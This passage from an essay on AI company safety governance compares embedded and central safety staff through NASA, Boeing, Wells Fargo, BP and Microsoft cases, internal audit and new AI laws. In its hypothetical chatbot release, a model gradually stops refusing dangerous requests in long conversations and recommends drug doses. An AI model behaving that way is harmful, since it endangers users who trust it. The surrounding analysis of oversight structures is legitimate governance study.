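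The board also found that NASA's system safety engineers, who look for hazards across a whole vehicle, worked apart from mainstream engineers and had too little power to influence design. Supporters of embedding make a similar criticism of central AI safety teams. The board's findings therefore do not support a remote safety department. One of its preferred models, the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, avoids this problem by making its technical authority responsible for safety, instead of leaving safety to an office that only checks other people's work. Key headquarters staff also rotate through posts in the field. By the time of the board's report, the Navy had logged more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

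The board also admired the Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies rockets for the US Air Force and has its own laboratories. Launches it was involved in failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. Independent checking may not explain the whole gap. The two groups may have flown different rockets, and a customer who pays for independent checks probably spends more on reliability in general.

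The Columbia Accident Investigation Board predicted that NASA's vigilance would fade as memories of the accident did, so it wanted changes to the organization as well as greater care. A follow-up review by NASA applied the board's criticism to the whole agency and listed a lack of authority and independence in its safety and engineering organizations. NASA set up a technical authority, and the shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew before it retired in 2011.

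That record is encouraging but weak evidence. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. If the risk had stayed at that level, the chance of 22 flights in a row without a loss would still have been about 68%. An AI company that goes a year without a serious incident after a reorganization has similar difficulty proving that the reorganization worked.

### Boeing's engineers and the people who approve its designs

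Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing's board set up a committee to review how the company designed airplanes, and in 2019 the board accepted the committee's proposal to put every engineer under the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. Many engineers had previously answered mainly to the managers of airplane programs, who also had to worry about costs and delivery dates.

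A 2020 law required a panel of outside experts to examine Boeing's safety culture. The panel included people from NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines, unions and other manufacturers. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, conducted over 250 interviews, and published their findings in February 2024 as the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*.

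More than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on the FAA's behalf. They are deeply embedded in the company, which pays them, but their authority comes from the government. In 2021 Boeing separated the organization that manages this work from the design engineers and business units. The panel found that the change reduced opportunities to interfere with these employees' decisions. Managers could still retaliate through pay or through the rankings used in furloughs, and some employees described reassignments they had not requested.

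Some of the engineers in this group had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones, and Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. The company supervisor who controlled an engineer's pay and career could also help assess her work for the FAA.

Boeing announced the right kind of change and partly carried it out, but more than two years later, some of the people it was meant to protect hadn't noticed much difference. An outsider judging an AI company's new reporting lines would therefore want to know who assigns the safety staff's work and writes their performance reviews, which the organization chart may not show.

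Human factors experts study how people use equipment and why they make mistakes with it. While Boeing was developing the 757 and 767, its human factors experts worked closely with pilots and engineers in the Seattle area, and the FAA panel considered their work the gold standard of that time. Reorganization, decentralization, job cuts and the relocation of Boeing's headquarters then eroded their influence. The panel did not separate the effects of these changes, so decentralization may be only partly to blame. But in their best years the experts worked close to both the product and one another. A company that places one specialist in each product group keeps her close to the product but separates her from other specialists.

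Other findings favor keeping safety work close to ordinary teams. Boeing employees preferred to take concerns to their own managers instead of using Speak Up, the company's confidential reporting system, whose anonymity they distrusted. The panel thought going to a manager might work well, but it couldn't verify that managers recorded these concerns and resolved them systematically. The panel also praised a program that teaches safety principles to groups of employees, who then share them in their own work areas. The program resembles Microsoft's network of responsible AI champions.

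Nobody could show how much safer Boeing had become. When the panel asked for measurements of whether the steps to support the FAA's delegates were working, Boeing provided none. In January 2024, a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. A new reporting line for design engineers was unlikely to prevent that factory failure. According to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations and was still tracking their completion in September 2024.

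### Wells Fargo's risk officers

Wells Fargo, a large US bank, set sales goals for its branches so high that managers expected only half the regions to meet them. Some employees responded by opening accounts without customers' permission. Between January 2011 and March 2016, the bank fired about 5,300 people for improper sales practices. Its independent directors then hired a law firm to investigate, and the firm conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The directors published the results in Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017).

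Each of the bank's businesses had its own risk officer, who reported to the head of that business and had only a secondary "dotted line" to the corporate risk staff. The chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, could persuade the businesses to change, or he could report a problem to the chief executive and the board, but he could not give the businesses orders.

Management favored this arrangement because it believed that risks arise within each business and that the people there should manage them. It also credited the approach with bringing the bank through the 2008 financial crisis relatively unscathed. The argument for embedding AI safety staff is similar. Management may well have been right about lending, where knowing the borrowers helps. A bad loan eventually costs the business that made it, but aggressive sales goals made the business look successful for years, so its leaders had much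 less reason to want those goals examined.

The head of the retail bank, Carrie Tolstedt, did not want outsiders to examine them. In 2012 Lisa Stevens, who led the bank's West Coast operations, told Loughlin that the goals were unrealistic. Tolstedt later called Stevens and told her to stop talking to Loughlin. Loughlin told Stevens the instruction was ridiculous, but he couldn't overrule Tolstedt. The directors concluded that Tolstedt and her risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, had worked to keep problems from reaching people outside the retail bank. Among other things, they had kept the board from learning how many employees the bank had fired for sales violations.

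In the autumn of 2013, Russ Anderson's secondary reporting line moved to Loughlin, while Tolstedt remained her boss. Loughlin thought she became more open with him afterwards, but never open enough. A company that embeds its safety staff and gives them a secondary reporting line to a central head of safety might get a similarly small improvement.

But the central staff also made serious mistakes. The bank's chief operational risk officer knew the retail bank was firing about 1,000 people a year for sales violations, and she thought the number was low for such a large business. By late 2014 Loughlin himself believed the retail bank had made good progress, and in February 2015 a report to the board lowered the risk rating from high to medium. Los Angeles sued the bank three months later. The auditors had reviewed the relevant controls and found them largely effective. OFIA's *In the Matter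 of Carrie Tolstedt* (2022), which summarizes a banking regulator's case over the scandal, lists the bank's former chief auditor among those charged, along with Tolstedt and Russ Anderson.

Independence is of limited use to people who get most of their information from the business they are checking, because the business can easily reassure them. The same could happen to a central reviewer at an AI company who sees only the test results that a product team chooses to send her.

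Wells Fargo moved 4,100 risk employees from its businesses to its central risk organization in 2016 and planned to move another 1,100 in 2017. Its directors wrote that the board should have done this sooner, and that events had shown that a strong central risk function is the best way to manage risk. They may be right, but their figures do not prove it.

One sign of unwanted accounts was that customers never put money into them. The share of new accounts that customers funded fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then recovered to more than 95% by 2016. The recovery began in 2013, when the bank slowed the growth of its sales goals and started paying more attention to the problem. Most of the improvement came before the bank centralized its risk staff. Easing the pressure to sell seems to have mattered at least as much as changing who managed the risk staff.

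Wells Fargo moved thousands of risk staff to new managers within two years as it centralized risk management, but convincing its regulator that the new system worked took much longer. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee concluded that the bank's previous management and board had failed to repair the damage after 2016. In 2018 the Federal Reserve limited the bank's growth until it improved its governance and risk management, and the limit stayed in place until June 2025.

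### BP's safety staff after Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and caused a huge oil spill. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) names corporate governance and safety culture among the key issues in the accident.

BP reorganized without waiting for that inquiry. In September 2010 its incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley, announced a new safety division under Mark Bly, who would report directly to him. The division would place its own experts in BP's operating units, including refineries and exploration projects, and audit those units against common standards, according to SHP's *BP launches new safety unit* (2010).

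Of the remedies in these cases, BP's is closest to the version of Ruth's move in which she changes only her seat and not her central manager. BP also gave its specialists authority to intervene on safety and operational risk, according to its annual report, quoted by PropertyCasualty360 (2011). The report says the business line remained accountable for running operations, while the safety division provided checks "independent of the business line."

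BP had already appointed a new safety chief after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and that had not prevented the disaster in the Gulf. According to Claims Journal's *BP to Restructure, Create New Safety Unit* (2010), a spokesman said Bly's position would be stronger because he would have representatives in each business unit who could intervene if practices fell short of BP's standards. BP was also reviewing its incentives, which critics said encouraged managers to put profits and cost-cutting ahead of safety.

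If the spokesman was right about the earlier safety chiefs, BP had learned that a head of safety at headquarters has little influence without people in the business units. But BP's plans and its own description of them do not show how often the embedded staff intervened or whether managers obeyed. According to a commentary published by Harvard's Belfer Center, even the commission investigating the spill had not fully assessed BP's safety culture. The commentary also stressed BP's oversight of its contractors, which is a further difficulty because another company, Transocean, owned and operated the rig. A safety specialist in a BP unit may have much less power over a contractor's crew than over BP's managers.

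### Security specialists at Microsoft and other software companies

Computer security is the closest of these fields to AI safety, because the specialists work on software and often for the same companies. Microsoft began its Trustworthy Computing effort in 2002, after Bill Gates told employees to put security ahead of new features. In September 2014, during a round of layoffs, the company ended Trustworthy Computing as a standalone group. It moved much of the security work into its cloud engineering division and other staff into its legal department. Scott Charney, the group's head, said the change would embed the staff more fully in engineering and that they would keep their company-wide responsibility for secure development. Microsoft later gave a similar reason for shrinking its Ethics and Society team.

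In 2023, hackers linked to China used a Microsoft signing key to pose as legitimate users and read the email of senior US officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major hacks, reported in April 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. It called the company's security culture inadequate and said Microsoft had drifted from the priorities Bill Gates had set.

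Nine years passed between the two events, and the business changed enormously as customers moved to the cloud, so it is hard to tell how much the 2014 reorganization mattered. The board mainly criticized Microsoft's culture and priorities. The reorganization may have contributed to the decline, or it may have been another result of the company giving security less priority than it once had.

Microsoft responded to the review board's criticism in May 2024 by announcing that it would place deputy chief information security officers in its product groups, under the company's central security chief, rather than pull all its security specialists back into one central group. It also tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. The deputies resemble BP's embedded safety staff, although it is unclear from their title whether they can stop a product. Outsiders will have trouble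 checking how well this works, because the US government dismissed the board's members in January 2025 and the board can no longer follow up.

Many other software companies combine central and embedded security staff. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a long-running study of security programs at more than 100 companies, records which security activities each company carries out. The companies have a central software security group, and many also have security champions in their development teams. Those with champions have tended to score higher.

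This evidence is useful because the study does not start from disasters. But a BSIMM score counts activities rather than breaches, and building a network of champions is one of those activities. Companies with larger budgets are also more likely to be able to afford both champions and the other activities. The study shows that the combination is workable and common among companies that take security seriously enough to participate, but it does not establish that champions prevent attacks.

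### Applying these cases to AI companies

Inquiries usually follow failures, so they provide little evidence about embedding that works. Suppose 200 companies run equally risky businesses, 100 with embedded risk staff and 100 with a central risk team, and three companies in each group suffer a disaster. Investigators would probably find that the embedded risk officers were too close to the business, and they might find that the central ones were too remote to understand it. All six inquiries could be accurate even though the two structures were equally safe.

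The Columbia board partly avoided this problem by studying organizations with good safety records. However, the three it chose all had independent safety programs, and it did not look for organizations that had stayed safe with dependent ones. Wells Fargo's embedded risk officers may have done good work before and during the 2008 crisis, but that claim entered an official account only because a scandal later led to an investigation.

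Safety staff in older industries can also appeal to clearer standards. The Navy has written requirements for submarine safety, and a program manager needs approval from outside the program to depart from them. Even at Wells Fargo, anyone with access to the data could count the accounts that customers never used. AI developers have fewer tests that everyone accepts. Competent researchers may disagree about how to test whether a model would deceive its users and what result should stop a release.

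The lack of agreed tests makes independence more important in one respect, because decisions that depend on judgment are more easily influenced by the interests of whoever makes them. But it also strengthens part of the case for embedding, because a central reviewer who does not know the model well is more likely to make mistakes without an agreed standard.

An AI company could copy some of these remedies sooner than others. Giving safety staff their own budget, computing power and access to models would let them check a product team's claims, which NASA's safety staff could not do. A company could do this without waiting for the whole industry to agree on a test. A technical authority with sole power to grant waivers would need written requirements first, and leaders who stay long enough to enforce them. The director of the Navy's nuclear propulsion program serves for at least eight years,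 whereas Johannes Heidecke led safety systems at OpenAI for about two.

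## Keeping specialists close to products without giving up their independence

After Deepwater Horizon, BP put safety experts in its operating units but had them report to a central chief. The third position in the debate over embedding is that AI companies can do much the same. Embedding helps mainly because specialists work close to the product team, and it does harm mainly when that team's managers also manage them. A company can move specialists into a product team without changing who manages them, so it may get most of the benefit without most of the harm.

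It also matters who can overrule a safety specialist. Someone always can, because even a head of safety answers to a chief executive, and OpenAI's chief executive may decide on a release without waiting for its Safety Advisory Group. But if a product head can reject an objection alone, nobody else may ever hear it. Objections would probably be rejected less casually if only the chief executive could reject them and had to give the board written reasons.

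A specialist who reports to a central manager but spends every day with the chatbot team may still start to treat the team's deadline as her own. The team may also see her as an inspector and stop inviting her to meetings. And if the central manager rarely sees her work, he or she may ask the product head how she is doing, which gives the product head back some of the influence the arrangement was meant to remove.

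### Schuett's three lines

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes instead that some people work close to the product and others stay independent of it. In his version of the three lines model, the people who build the product are the first line, the risk management and legal teams make up most of the second, and internal audit is the third. A chief risk officer is accountable for the risk management process.

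Schuett thinks companies should arguably not give second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics and policy teams, which rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. If he is right, a company could embed many of its safety specialists in product teams and lose little independence, provided a separate risk team had the skill and power to challenge them. That condition was hard to meet when he wrote in 2022, because risk teams at the large technology companies mostly dealt with dangers to the business, such as lawsuits, and medium-sized AI laboratories usually had no risk team.

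In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues for the third line, internal audit. Many board members work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. The chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the internal auditor tells the board how far to trust that report. She might ask why the company tests for some dangerous abilities and not others, or whether the people who built a model are playing down worrying results. She might also sit in on meetings to check whether staff follow the safety rules or only complete the paperwork. An engineer whose boss has threatened to fire him for speaking up could go to her, because she does not answer to management.

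The main developers of advanced AI did not seem to have an internal audit function as of 2024. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covers the practical questions, including how much technical information auditors need and whether a company should use its own staff or outsiders. Outsiders are more independent, but every additional person with access to an unreleased model is a security risk.

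The three lines model is widely used, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, three quarters of those who knew the model said their organization followed it. Schuett treats this popularity as only weak evidence that the model works, since companies may keep using it out of habit. The evidence for internal audit alone is slightly better. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers whose units had been through an audit perceived a larger fall in risk than other managers did. But these are only perceptions, and the managers may have felt safer simply because an auditor had visited.

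### One release through three checks

Suppose Ruth's company wants its chatbot to hold spoken conversations, and three people have a part in checking the release.

| | Ruth | Daniel | Amina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Specialist in the chatbot group | Central reviewer | Internal auditor |
| Manager | Head of the chatbot group | Chief risk officer | Head of audit, who reports to the board |
| What they check | The feature while the group builds it | The finished version and the model behind it | Whether Ruth's and Daniel's checks work |
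| Power | Can advise and record a disagreement | Can withhold approval | Can report to the board |

The chatbot group plans to let users upload a recording so that the bot can speak in any voice. Ruth points out that criminals could use this to imitate a victim's relatives, and the group agrees to offer six actors' voices instead. The change takes little work because nobody has built the feature yet. She also asks for a limit on the length of conversations, but her manager refuses because he expects long conversations to be the main attraction. She can't overrule him, but company rules require her to note the disagreement in the file that goes to Daniel.

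Daniel receives the file four weeks before the launch. Because of Ruth's note, he tests two-hour conversations and finds that the model gradually stops refusing dangerous requests. Late in a conversation, it recommends drug doses that it would not have discussed at the start. The homework tutor runs on the same model and has the same fault, so Daniel warns the tutor group too.

Daniel then withholds approval. The second line in Schuett's model challenges the builders but does not automatically have a veto, so this company has added one. The head of the chatbot group appeals to the chief executive, who may overrule Daniel if she explains her reasons to the board in writing. The chief executive decides to wait, and fixing the fault delays the launch by three weeks.

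Amina checks whether staff followed the rules; she does not test the voice feature. Later that year she reviews 20 releases and finds that nobody recorded a disagreement in 14 of the files. She interviews the specialists and learns that several managers had asked them to leave disagreements out of the files. Daniel could not easily have discovered this, because he saw only the files. Amina's head of audit reports the practice to the board, which orders the chief executive to stop it.

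Without Ruth's note, Daniel might have tested only short conversations and approved the release. To avoid ending up like Wells Fargo's central risk staff, he needs his own access to the model and enough time to run tests that nobody in the chatbot group suggested.

### Delay, duplicated work and diffused responsibility

Reviews delay launches. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks an internal auditor would plausibly have found flaws in some of OpenAI's methods, which might have delayed the release by weeks or months. He argues that such a delay can also be good for the company, noting that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. But investors saw those mistakes, and a company has less financial reason to wait when a fault is likely to stay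 hidden.

A company can reduce the delay by sending only its riskier releases to the central reviewer. Suppose a review takes two weeks, and one release in ten has a fault that takes another three weeks to repair. If every release goes through review, the average delay is 2.3 weeks. If only the riskiest fifth does, and that fifth includes every faulty release, the average falls to 0.7 weeks. The saving depends on sorting the releases correctly, and a product group that sorts its own releases has a reason to call them low-risk. Daniel's team could do the sorting, or Amina could check a sample of the releases that skipped review.

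The lines can also duplicate each other's work. If Ruth has already run 500 test conversations, Daniel would waste time repeating them all, but he can't simply trust her results. He could repeat 50 and spend the remaining time on tests she did not run. Schuett thinks companies should accept some duplication for catastrophic risks, where a gap is worse than wasted effort.

Diffused responsibility is harder to fix. Critics of the model say that when several people are in charge, nobody really is. Suppose that Ruth, working alone, would catch 80% of serious faults. If Daniel then caught 80% of those she missed, together they would catch 96%. But if each relaxed because the other was also checking, and caught only half of the faults that reached them, together they would catch 75%, less than Ruth would alone. The company can counter this by recording what each of them missed, and by keeping the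 head of the chatbot group accountable for the product even after Daniel approves it.

Executives often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and few people know both auditing and AI. An auditor who doesn't understand how a model works could confirm that every form was complete without noticing that a test was useless.

### Microsoft's and Anthropic's versions

Microsoft's hub-and-spoke model resembles the first two lines of defense, with champions in the product groups and the Office of Responsible AI at the center. The champions' groups presumably decide how much this extra work counts towards promotion. In the hardest cases, the office can raise a risk with Microsoft's senior leaders, but it cannot make them give the risk more weight than the launch.

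Microsoft also has internal auditors, but Schuett found that internal audit teams at large technology companies often neglected AI's risks to society. He suggested that an ethics board such as Microsoft's Aether Committee could take on some third-line work if it were independent of management.

Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks, Anthropic gave much of the authority to one senior person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer approved decisions to train or release certain models, together with the chief executive in the most important cases. The officer also oversaw resources for carrying out the policy, received anonymous reports of breaches, and had to tell the board about serious ones. Safety staff could therefore work closely with model developers and still take a concern to someone with recognised authority over launches.

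The officer was not independent of research, however. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic cofounder and its chief science officer, took the post in 2024. Researchers would find it hard to ignore someone of his standing, and he would understand their evidence. But he was partly judging work he helped to lead, and an employee might hesitate to bring him a complaint about it. It would be safer for the employee to tell an internal auditor who reported to the board.

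His power also depended on the policy. Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). An officer who enforces a company's own rules loses some of his power when the company relaxes them, even if his title and reporting line stay the same.

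### What laws and voluntary codes require

Recent rules on advanced AI deal more with who is responsible for risk than with where safety staff sit. The European Union's AI Act places obligations on companies that provide the most advanced models in the EU, and the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet them. Companies that sign the chapter promise to define who is responsible for managing serious risks at each level of the organization and to give those people adequate resources. According to the chapter, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that the staff who assess these risks are independent enough. A company could do all this with embedded staff, but it would be harder if their product managers could punish them for reporting bad news.

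Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on these models began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies most of its duties to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes their approach to "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes." The processes include reviewing risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. The law does not specify who does this review or whom they report to, and it does not ban embedding safety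 staff in product teams.

A voluntary promise can still become harder to abandon, because a developer must follow its own framework and may not make materially misleading statements about doing so. If the framework says that reviewers report outside the product groups, and moving them under product managers would be a material change, the company would have to publish and justify that change within 30 days. These rules also give companies a reason to be vague about reporting lines in their frameworks.

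The California law also covers only catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to make a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Meta's disputes over chatbots and children would fall outside it. An earlier draft required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. California and New York, the other two states with frontier AI safety laws, do not require these audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The engrossed version of the bill, which predates the signed act, requires the auditor to assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel responsible for such implementation"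 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). That version also gives the auditor access to the materials she reasonably needs and bars the company from tying her fee to the result.

The word "empowerment" gives an auditor grounds to say that an appointment means little if a company's head of safety cannot get computing power or reach the chief executive. But the audit covers compliance with the act, so it would not necessarily show whether a particular release was wise. The Illinois provisions on frameworks and audits do not prevent a company from embedding its specialists in product teams.

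Both states also require large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In Illinois, the company must give its officers and directors a quarterly summary of the reports, so a concern can reach the board without a product manager's consent.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026, which is voluntary and has no legal force. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures resemble the upper levels of Schuett's model. Their value will depend on what the auditors may see and publish, and on whether the board committees hear from safety staff directly or only through executives.

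### Questions for a company that announces embedding

No company has to answer these questions when it announces that it is moving its safety staff closer to its products, but reporters, investors and employees can ask them.

1. Who sets the specialists' pay and writes their performance reviews? If the answer is a central manager, whose opinion does that manager rely on?
2. What share of the specialists' time does the company protect for safety work, and who acts if they get less?
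3. Who can stop a launch, and who can overrule that person? Does the board find out?
4. How often did safety staff delay, change or stop a launch in the past year, and how often did someone overrule them?
5. Who is responsible for risks that cross products, and can that person see every product group's test results?

A count of blocked launches isn't enough to answer the fourth question. Suppose two companies each review 200 releases in a year and block none. At the first, reviewers ask for 60 changes and product groups make 55 of them. At the second, reviewers ask for three changes and get one. The first company's reviewers clearly have more influence, even though neither company blocked a launch. It would also help to know how serious the five refused changes were, and to have the same figures for the year before the move.

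Both the specialists and their managers should answer these questions, and answer them again a year or two later, because a company may only partly implement its new reporting lines, as Boeing did.
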